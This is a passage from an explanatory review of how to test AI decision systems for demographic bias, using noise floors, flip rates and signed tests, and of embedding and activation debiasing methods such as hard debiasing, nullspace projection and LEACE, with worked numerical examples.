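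A flip rate close to the floor is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. In the example with chances of 50% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 10,000 pairs to put the one-point excess two standard errors above zero, even if the floor were known exactly. Comparing the two rates directly would need only about 200 pairs to meet the same standard, because the excess flip rate grows with the square of the difference between the two rates.

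A high floor is also a problem in itself, because identical applications get different decisions by chance. This violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike, even if it affects every group equally.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much the decisions of language models acting as clinical agents vary when the patient's description is identical. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each. In each run, the model rated the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided whether to admit the patient, chose a painkiller and wrote up the case. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions from each run.

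Ten runs form 45 pairs. If three runs end in yes and seven in no, 3 × 7 = 21 of them disagree, so the estimated floor for that decision is 21/45, or 47%. For the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the floor averaged 8.7% across all cases and decisions. The average for each decision ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for that last decision, so some of the disagreement may come from the vague question.

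Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs, so all the disagreement was in the other 21. Five other models had very different floors on the same cases.

| Model | Noise floor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | 3.7% to 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.6% |
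| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1% to 24.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4% to 28.4% |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are the two smallest models in the table whose size is public, yet they have the lowest and highest floors. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model has the same floor as a similar model.

Much of the floor depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At temperature zero, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer gave the same decisions in all five runs, and Phi-3 Mini's floor fell to 2.7%. But gpt-oss-20b, which they used through a hosting company, still had a floor of 2.3% at that setting. Earlier research traces such differences partly to rounding errors that vary with how a server groups users' requests.

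Testing at temperature zero is no substitute for testing at the higher temperature an employer actually uses. In a simple yes-or-no decision, a model at temperature zero gives its more likely answer. A change in the chance of a yes from 49% to 51% would flip the decision every time, while a change from 60% to 90% would never flip it. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, but that result applies only if the employer also uses such a vote in practice.

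An early trial by the same team shows how easily noise can be mistaken for discrimination. The trial used only four cases and one run of each version. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning the original description flipped 5 of 24. The researchers later found that they had reworded one prompt in the original runs, so those five flips were not purely random.

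### Names, credentials and wording

Irrelevant features other than demographic signals can also change a decision. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built 3,000 short cases, or vignettes, in ten fields including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Each had one of three kinds of change. For example, a demographic change replaced "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington", an authority change replaced a leading analyst at JP Morgan with a retail investor's blog, and a framing change replaced "95% of patients survived" with "5% of patients died".

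About 5% of the 300 control pairs flipped, which gives an estimate of the noise floor. These pairs differed only in punctuation or in a synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". The table gives average flip rates for 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Field | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
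| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| The nine fields other than finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing matter more than demographics, and that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the overall averages for authority and framing are close to the 5% baseline and fall below it without finance. Some of the authority changes in finance may also be relevant to the decision, since an investor has reason to trust a professional analyst more than an unknown blogger.

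The low flip rate for demographic changes does not rule out a demographic effect either, because a modest effect would raise the rate only slightly. Using a single 5% baseline for all models makes the comparison even harder. That baseline looks far too high for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, which changed none of their decisions when the names changed, and it may be too low for less stable models.

The samples were also much smaller than the total of 3,000 vignettes. Each model decided about 300 cases, only ten for each combination of field and type of change, so one flip moved a combination's rate by ten points. Basu and Chakraborty corrected for testing 330 combinations of model, field and change. After that correction, a single biased combination would need five flips out of ten to be statistically significant if no other combination had a notable result. Pooling the models gives about 110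 cases per field and type of change, and the 10.9% rate for authority in hiring still has a confidence interval of 6.4% to 18.1%.

Decisions flipped more often on more realistic cases. When GPT-5.2 judged vignettes based on the records of real US defendants, 7.5% of its decisions flipped when the name changed, compared with 3.7% across all 11 models on the invented criminal cases. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the difference could come from the richer records or from the model.

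Basu and Chakraborty also tried to reduce flips by having the language model extract facts into a form and then applying a fixed rule to make the decision. In their lending rule, good credit earns two points, and stable employment and low debt earn one each. An applicant with at least two points gets the loan. The rule doesn't use the name, but the name can still affect how the model fills in the form.

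| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate when a fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Seven of the nine models tested this way became more consistent. Opus stayed the same, and GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. Results also differed by field. In hiring, the fixed rule eliminated flips. In education, flips from authority changes rose from 0.9% to 12.2% and flips from framing changes from 0.0% to 16.3%, though the two sets of results cover somewhat different cases and models. A fixed rule can amplify extraction errors when one changed entry on the form is enough to cross the cut-off. The comparison measured only flips, so it does not show whether the rule's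 decisions were better. Rubric features rest on a similar idea, and whether they improve decisions also needs testing.

### Sensitivity to any edit

Repeated runs capture only part of the noise. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models that review the work of call-centre staff. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers varied 13 features, including the employee's gender, politeness and past performance scores.

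On average, the share of answers that flipped ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least consistent. Across all 18 models, changing the employee's gender flipped 6.8% of answers and changing only an ethnically distinctive name flipped 6.0%, while rerunning the same transcript with no changes flipped 3.8%. Information about past performance had the strongest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of answers, even though it cannot change what the employee said on the call. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

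The extra three points for gender may reflect substantial effects. If repeats of both versions had differed 3.8% of the time, an excess of 0.03 would correspond to a typical shift of about 17 percentage points in the chance of a yes (0.17² ≈ 0.03). But the shifts could go in either direction and might not be caused by gender. The model with the 13.0% flip rate was the most sensitive to edits, even though its noise floor was zero because it always gave the same answer when given the same transcript again. Such a model might also change its answer if one man's name replaced another, and only a control edit of that kind can separate a reaction to gender from a reaction to any new name.

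### Several groups and several kinds of decision

A test with more than two groups needs a noise floor based on the same number of runs as there are groups. The AgentFairBench study shows why. Morla and colleagues gave models the same profile under names from six combinations of race and gender. Suppose a model answers yes to every version with a probability of 10%. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time. Comparing the 47% with the 18% would suggest a large bias where none exists.

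The same problem affects scores. With normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two scores. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues mistakenly read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. Comparing six versions with six repeats of one version, or comparing two groups at a time, avoids this problem.

Their results also show that a flip rate and a test of direction can lead to different conclusions. In one hiring test, the models were prompted to imagine an advocate and a sceptic debating each candidate. Claude Haiku changed up to 20.8% of its decisions from those it made for the white man's version, but its scores showed no statistically significant difference between groups. Claude Fable changed at most 4.2%, yet its scores did differ significantly by group. Haiku's decisions were much noisier, while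 Fable had a small effect that recurred across profiles.

Unequal treatment can also begin before the final decision, if an agent demands more evidence from some applicants than from others. Morla and colleagues let the models request more information before deciding, but never supplied any. In the hiring test, Haiku requested more information for 16.7% of the versions with Black women's names, 10.0% of those with white men's names and 8.3% of those with white women's names. With 60 decisions per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78), and the researchers found no significant group difference for the other model or in the other fields. A near-significant result they had reported earlier came from a programming error that discarded two thirds of the main model's data.

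A full test would have to supply the missing information and follow what happens next, because a request for another document can delay an applicant even if the final decision stays the same.

### Why consistency is not fairness

A system that accepts everyone or rejects everyone has a flip rate of zero, and one close to either extreme has little room for flips. In AgentFairBench, Haiku approved 93.8% of loan applications designed to be borderline, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0%. A low flip rate is weaker evidence of fairness for Haiku than for Llama, because so few of Haiku's decisions were close.

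A system can also reproduce biased labels consistently through a feature that the test never changes, such as the career break in the engineering firm's applications. If the system had learned from past decisions to reject everyone with a break, the flip rate for swapped names and the noise floor would both be zero, even if it turned away many more qualified women than men.

Decisions that stay the same across groups can still harm everyone. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a clinical agent that gives all patients too little pain relief would pass a test that changes only the patient's group. Checking its decisions against existing medical practice might not help, because that practice may have the same fault.

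Two people can receive the same decision for different reasons. Using credit data, Popoola and Sheppard matched applicants to financially similar people from another group and estimated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In a German dataset of 1,000 applicants, about 90% of people received the same prediction as their match but for different reasons under three existing fairness methods, compared with 68% without any fairness method. Some difference in reasons is unavoidable because matched applicants still have somewhat different finances.

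Their matching also depends on the recorded outcomes being right. It pairs only people with the same label, so if a past lender wrongly rejected a creditworthy woman, her match would be a man who was also rejected. The comparison could then show perfect agreement and miss the bias in her label.

### Running a consistency test

The engineering firm could begin with 200 past applications, each in a male and a female version. It should run both versions several times, because repeated runs of both are needed to calculate the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and using the normal operating settings. They also advise reporting each kind of decision separately and repeating the test whenever a hosted model may have changed.

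More repeats do not make up for too few cases. In the clinical study, the floor was 13.6% with four cases and 8.7% with 16. For their six-group design, Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 profiles with three repeats each.

The firm then needs control edits of about the same size as the edits under test. It could replace a man's name with another man's name that suggests a similar age and social class, or replace a word with a synonym. If these edits flip as many decisions as changing the applicant's sex does, the flip rate is not evidence that the system responds to sex in particular.

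A signed test, which checks whether flips favour one group, should accompany the flip rate. Suppose that, with one run per version, 40 of the 200 pairs flip, a rate of 20% that is barely above a noise floor of 19%. In 29 of those 40 pairs only the man gets an interview, and in 11 only the woman does. McNemar's test treats each flip as a coin toss, because both directions should be equally likely if both versions have the same chance of an interview. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.6% of the time. The system therefore appears to favour men by (29 − 11) ÷ 200, or 9 percentage points.

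McNemar's test, like an average gap, can miss effects that cancel each other out, so the firm should also run it separately for each type of post.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With three protected attributes and four types of post, the firm would run 12 tests. If these were independent and the system had no bias, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below the usual 0.05 threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, used by Basu and Chakraborty and by Morla and colleagues, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results counted as significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 12, or 0.0042, the next with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one. The result of 0.0064 from McNemar's test would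 be convincing on its own, but if it were the smallest of the 12 and the next were 0.03, it would no longer count as significant, and the firm would need more applications to settle the question.

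## Removing associations from embeddings and language models

Embedding debiasing changes the numbers inside a model so that they contain less information about social groups. Some methods try to remove the association between a group and a trait, so that "engineer" is no closer to "he" than to "she". Others try to remove information about group membership, so that a program cannot predict from an application's embedding whether the applicant is a woman. This is harder, but it would also reduce the harm from biased labels.

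### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, which represent each word as 300 numbers. Arithmetic on these numbers can solve analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produced the stereotype in the paper's title. They proposed a method called hard debiasing, which needs only lists of words.

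The program first finds a gender direction. It takes ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair. The ten differences don't point in exactly the same way, partly because words have other meanings, as "man" does in "man the station". The program therefore computes the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. This gender direction, *g*, is a unit vector of 300 numbers.

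The next step, neutralising, removes the gender component from every word that is not gendered by definition. "Queen" and "father" keep theirs. The component of a word *w* is *w* · *g*, the sum of the products of the two lists, number by number. The program subtracts it and rescales the result to a length of 1:

*v* = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

new *w* = *v* ÷ length of *v*

Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the gender direction *g* is (1, 0, 0), with positive values meaning male. If "engineer" is (0.28, 0.768, 0.576), its gender component is 0.28. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.768, 0.576), which has a length of 0.96, and dividing by 0.96 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). In a real embedding, *g* has 300 non-zero numbers, but the calculation is the same.

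Neutralising alone may not put "engineer" at the same distance from "he" and "she", because the pronouns can also differ outside the gender direction. Suppose "he" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The last step, equalising, replaces the part of each pronoun outside the gender direction with the pair's average, here (0.7, 0). It then gives the pronouns opposite gender components, each of size √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71, so that both vectors have length 1 again. "He" becomes (0.71, 0.7, 0) and "she" becomes (−0.71, 0.7, 0).

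| Stage | Cosine of "engineer" with "he" | Cosine of "engineer" with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| After neutralising | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| After equalising | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The method needs the ten pairs, a list of words that are gendered by definition and a list of pairs to equalise, but no data about real people. It removes any useful difference between the words in an equalised pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "to grandfather a regulation", which means to exempt existing cases from it. "Grandmother" has no such meaning, but after equalising, a program can no longer detect that "grandfather" fits the phrase better. They also offer a softer version that keeps more of the original distances but removes less of the bias.

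Race and religion have more than two categories, so *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) uses larger sets of group words instead of pairs. For each set, the program subtracts the set's average embedding from each word's embedding, then finds the few directions that best describe the remaining differences across all sets. Neutralising removes all of those directions. In embeddings of American Reddit posts, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group-related words and stereotyped traits rose from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. This measure doesn't compare groups, so it would also rise if every religion moved away from the trait words by the same amount. The word lists came from studies of American stereotypes, so other countries would need their own.

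### The bias that hard debiasing leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affects distances between neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this indirect bias remains after debiasing. From words not gendered by definition, they took the 500 that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". A program then sorted the 1,000 debiased embeddings into two clusters without information about which way each word had leaned.

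They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to recover each word's original gender leaning, then tested it on the other 4,000. They ran both tests on a second method, gender-neutral GloVe, which trains new embeddings so that most gender information ends up in one number that users can delete.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | Hard debiasing, after | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
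|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matches their former leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier gets right | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50% in both tests. Hard debiasing leaves so much of the association because it hardly changes the distances between neutral words. In the three-number example, suppose "mechanic" is (0.28, 0.96, 0) and "nurse" is (−0.28, −0.576, 0.768). Neutralising changes the cosine between "engineer" and "mechanic" from 0.82 to 0.80, and the cosine between "engineer" and "nurse" from −0.08 to 0. "Engineer" no longer leans towards "he", but is still close to "mechanic" and far from "nurse".

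Some of the clustering may reflect topic more than gender. The most female-leaning words include "breastfeeding" and "diets", and the most male-leaning include "teammates" and "knee surgery", so health and sport might form separate clusters in any embedding. This distinction matters little for hiring. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a CV classifier trained on biased decisions can learn to favour men from such stereotypical cues, even if it does not detect gender itself.

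Manzini and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour check for race and religion and found that the clusters remained there too, although removing more directions weakened them. The software by Friedrich and colleagues includes a method aimed at the separation itself. It learns a rotation that maps male words onto female words, applies it to the whole vocabulary, and averages the rotated and original embeddings. The method needs two lists of group words but no list of traits.

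### Erasing whatever a linear classifier can use

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses classifiers to find the directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a direction, and the program removes every embedding's component along it, as in neutralising. That classifier can then no longer predict gender, but a new one might, using a different direction. The program therefore trains another classifier on the altered embeddings and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

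They tested it on GloVe embeddings with 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%. The two clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found almost disappeared, but professions still tended to have neighbours that had shared their leaning before the removal (a correlation of 0.734, compared with 0.852 before).

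A small neural network still recovered the former leaning of 85.0% of the words. The type of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier does not mean that others will fail.

The engineering firm would need to know the sex of each past applicant used to fit this method, but not that of new applicants. The method destroys all information along the removed directions, including relevant information that correlates with group. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this loss using a classifier that labeled tweets in two dialects as happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, erasing dialect reduced accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The large drop in the second case is unsurprising, because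 guessing from dialect alone would have been right 80% of the time.

Running more rounds also does more damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed a single direction, the one between the average male-leaning and the average female-leaning word. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds did better on WEAT, which measures stereotype associations.

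### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves why removing one direction can be enough. The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding, so if men and women have the same average embedding, every linear score has the same average for both. The paper shows that equal average embeddings are both necessary and sufficient to stop a linear classifier from achieving a lower average error than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. The usual measures for training classifiers are convex, which roughly means that they penalise large mistakes at least in proportion to their size.

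Many changes to an embedding would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear change that alters the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − average)

*W* rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and independently, *P* keeps only the part that varies with the group, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from the original embedding *x*. LEACE requires no repeated training, and with two groups it removes at most one direction.

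Suppose each applicant's embedding has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numbers have a correlation of 0.5, and men and women differ on average only in the first. Setting the first number to zero turns (1.2, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). LEACE instead replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second number, which gives (0.4, 0.8). Both methods make the group averages equal, but LEACE preserves more of the original embedding.

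Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from short biographies embedded with BERT, an early language model. Accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. In a similar test, Ravfogel and colleagues used nullspace projection with up to 300 classifiers, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The comparison is not quite fair to nullspace projection, because Ravfogel and colleagues were trying to remove gender within each profession, not just in the data as a whole.

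That difference matters in hiring. Suppose 80 men and 20 women are engineers, and 20 men and 80 women are nurses. Suppose also that one number in each person's embedding has these averages.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | 8 |
| Nurses | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 |

LEACE, fitted to everyone, would leave this number unchanged because women and men have the same average overall. But among the engineers, women average three points more than men, so a firm that ranks only engineers could still treat women and men differently. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this problem by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses the same problem and contrasts erasure over a whole dataset with erasure within each class of the task.

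Equal averages do not protect against nonlinear models. Suppose that after erasure some number is always 0 for men, and is −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. A neural network can learn to use the number's distance from 0, which identifies everyone's sex. Even a cut-off at 0.5 would pick out half the women and no men. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average error and not every possible cut-off or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank one group above the other after the averages have been made equal.

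*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove the group signal by using a neural network to find it and then moving each embedding to where that network can no longer detect it. A different network may still detect the signal. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier nonlinear methods whose protection failed to generalise to other networks, and conjecture that full protection is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

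Fitting LEACE requires a group label for each example. LEACE removes all linear information about the group, along with some information that correlates with it. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines, preserves the relation between the embeddings and the task label. This may help maintain accuracy, but if the label is a biased hiring decision, SPLINCE will preserve the embeddings' relation to that decision too.

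### Adding swapped copies of texts

Changing the text a model learns from can also weaken an association. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies each training text, swaps the gendered words in the copy and adds the copy to the collection. If 900 sentences about engineers contain "he" and 300 contain "she", the copies reverse these numbers, so the enlarged collection has 1,200 of each.

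Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) describe a software library that includes this method in *FairLMs*. They note that the method requires the training texts and a list of sensitive terms, but nothing from the model. No one has to record which group any real person belongs to. However, an employer who buys a finished model usually has no access to its training texts and could not afford to retrain it on them.

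The employer can still apply the method to its own past applications. Each gender-swapped copy keeps the original decision, so if managers rejected a woman, the file gains an otherwise identical man marked as rejected. Names and pronouns then no longer predict the outcome, but the swap would not remove a penalty for career breaks.

Swapping destroys accurate information about how groups differ, such as the share of women in each occupation. It also creates false or impossible sentences, for example about men who have given birth. A program that swaps words mechanically will make grammatical errors, because "her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. A word list also cannot translate a text into another dialect.

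### Training a model to score both versions alike

A developer can instead train a model directly to give both members of a counterfactual pair the same score, as Garg and colleagues did with their toxicity classifier. Kondapally and colleagues applied this idea to dialect. They also found that rating two tweets side by side increases dialect bias.

The size of that increase varied by model. All three models showed a moderate gap in articulation when they rated the two versions separately, with effect sizes of about 0.59 to 0.69. An effect size is the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes were 52% larger on average when it rated the versions side by side. These are some of its average side-by-side ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

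| Trait | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Determination | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Laziness | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Unsophistication | 2.70 | 4.11 |

Kondapally and colleagues suggest that models treat traits such as politeness and rudeness as opposites, so a slight preference for one tweet grows when the model has to contrast it with the other. The order of the tweets may also contribute. The standard English tweet comes first in the prompt that names the dialects, and a model might rate the first text differently whatever its dialect.

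To reduce the bias, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means they trained it further on a small set of 1,376 examples. For both tweets in a pair, the target was the score the model had originally given the standard English version when scored alone. The researchers chose these scores because they were less negative, not because they considered standard English the norm. The test set had 173 examples.

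In separate ratings, fine-tuning reduced the effect size for half of the 12 traits and increased it for several others. The article lists intelligence and articulation as successes in its introduction but as failures in its results, so it is unclear which traits improved. In side-by-side ratings, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight. Fine-tuning used only targets for separate ratings, which may be why the improvement did not carry over. A firm whose system compares applicants would probably need to include comparisons in the training.

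A drop in refusals makes it harder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In separate ratings, the original model refused to rate 42% of the tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. After fine-tuning, it refused 5.5% and 2.9%. Kondapally and colleagues left refusals out of their analysis, so the before and after results cover partly different tweets. The model was also very inconsistent from one run to the next, which adds noise to a test with only 173 examples.

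Another method tested was to tell the model that the same meaning can appear in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its ratings. This sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results depended more on the wording and varied between runs.

Fine-tuning on pairs requires matched texts, which are hard to produce for dialect. It also trains the model to ignore any real difference in tone between the two versions. If the model scored the standard English tweet wrongly, it learns to make the same mistake for both. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that the method may equalize scores without removing the underlying association.

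### Changing a model's activations

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so some methods instead change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a text. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than on a social group. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, scrubbing increased the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Models rely heavily on parts of speech, so erasing gender might do much less damage, but the experiment shows that even a precise edit can seriously worsen a model's predictions if it removes information the model needs.

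Activation steering is a lighter change that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) describes an existing version for language models called FairSteer. FairSteer trains a linear classifier on examples of biased and unbiased behaviour to detect bias in the activations. When the classifier detects bias, FairSteer shifts the activations by the average difference between the biased and unbiased examples.

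Anderson and colleagues object that a direction can correlate with bias without causing it. They use activation patching to choose the layers where they steer the model. They run the model on a person's record and on a counterfactual version with a different value for the protected attribute, then repeat the first run with one layer's activations copied from the second. If the prediction changes, that layer carries some of the attribute's influence. They report improved counterfactual fairness on several prediction tasks, but the model they tested works with tables of data, not text. The method needs a counterfactual version of each record, which they had a language model write. They also warn that the direction they remove may carry unrelated information, because models store more features than they have separate directions for.

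Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, change individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation, in current language models. They first look for words that trigger stereotypes. They have the model complete sentences such as "The gender of this nurturing person is" and use entropy to measure how evenly it divides its probability between the possible groups. For two groups, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90% to 10% split. The words that produce the lowest entropy are the strongest triggers. For gender in Llama 3.1, the top adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

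The program then estimates how much each neuron just before the model's output contributes to these uneven predictions. It raises the neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the effects on the model's certainty about the group. A second version states the group in the sentence and looks for neurons that make the model predict different stereotyped words for different groups. In both versions, the program fixes the activations of the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

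Lin and colleagues tested three language models for bias by gender, nationality, profession and religion. They report less bias, including StereoSet scores closer to the neutral 50% for Llama 3.1, and describe the loss in general performance as minimal. The method needs names for the groups, sentence templates and a list of candidate words, but no data about individuals. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't be used on most commercial models. Fixing a neuron's value removes everything else the neuron contributed to the output, so performance may fall more on tasks outside the tests.

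The bias results also warrant some caution, because StereoSet has many faulty items and Lin and colleagues chose their trigger words for the same four attributes that it covers. CVs rarely include words like "nurturing", and screening them rarely requires the model to guess a gender, so the engineering firm would have to repeat its counterfactual tests on real applications after making such a change.

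## Whether removing associations makes decisions fairer

Suppose the engineering firm debiases its embeddings, and the WEAT effect size for technical jobs falls from 1.48 to almost zero. The firm still needs to know whether qualified women now have a better chance of an interview. Researchers call bias measured in the embeddings or language model intrinsic, and bias measured in the finished application, such as a gap in error rates between groups, extrinsic. Most direct tests have found a weak link or none between reducing intrinsic bias and reducing extrinsic bias, although much of the work on debiasing assumed that the first would lead to the second. A few tests have found that some of the improvement carries over to the application.

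### Embeddings and the applications built on them

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had checked the assumption that removing associations makes decisions fairer. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which also uses fragments of each word's spelling, and made many versions of each, some less biased than the original and some more biased. One method reduced bias by removing some of the training sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". The other adjusted the finished embeddings, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". Reversing either method increased the bias. Both methods also change which words are neighbours, so the leftover clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found after hard debiasing cannot explain the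 results.

The researchers measured each version with WEAT and then built applications on it. One application was coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may link "she" to the nurse instead of the farmer. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each application, they compared precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) between groups. If WEAT predicted bias in applications, versions with higher WEAT scores would have larger gaps in precision and recall.

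| Application | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, with one debiasing method only |

In English hate speech detection, two opposite trends cancelled out. As the WEAT score fell, recall gaps tended to shrink when the researchers adjusted the finished embeddings, but tended to grow when they changed the training text. The precision gap also depended on the embedding method. Before any debiasing, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

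Bias measured in word embeddings may fail to correlate with bias in applications partly because the tests measure different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*) point out that one of the WEAT tests concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations. When they repeated the experiment with words from each application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for coreference but still little or none for hate speech.

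*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the choice of dataset matters. An intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application showed almost no correlation (*r*² = 0.025) when the researchers computed it on a different dataset. However, matching the data does not always help. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found no dependable correlation even after correcting for mismatches. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 had been debiased, so the models may not have differed enough in bias to reveal a relationship.

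### What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model

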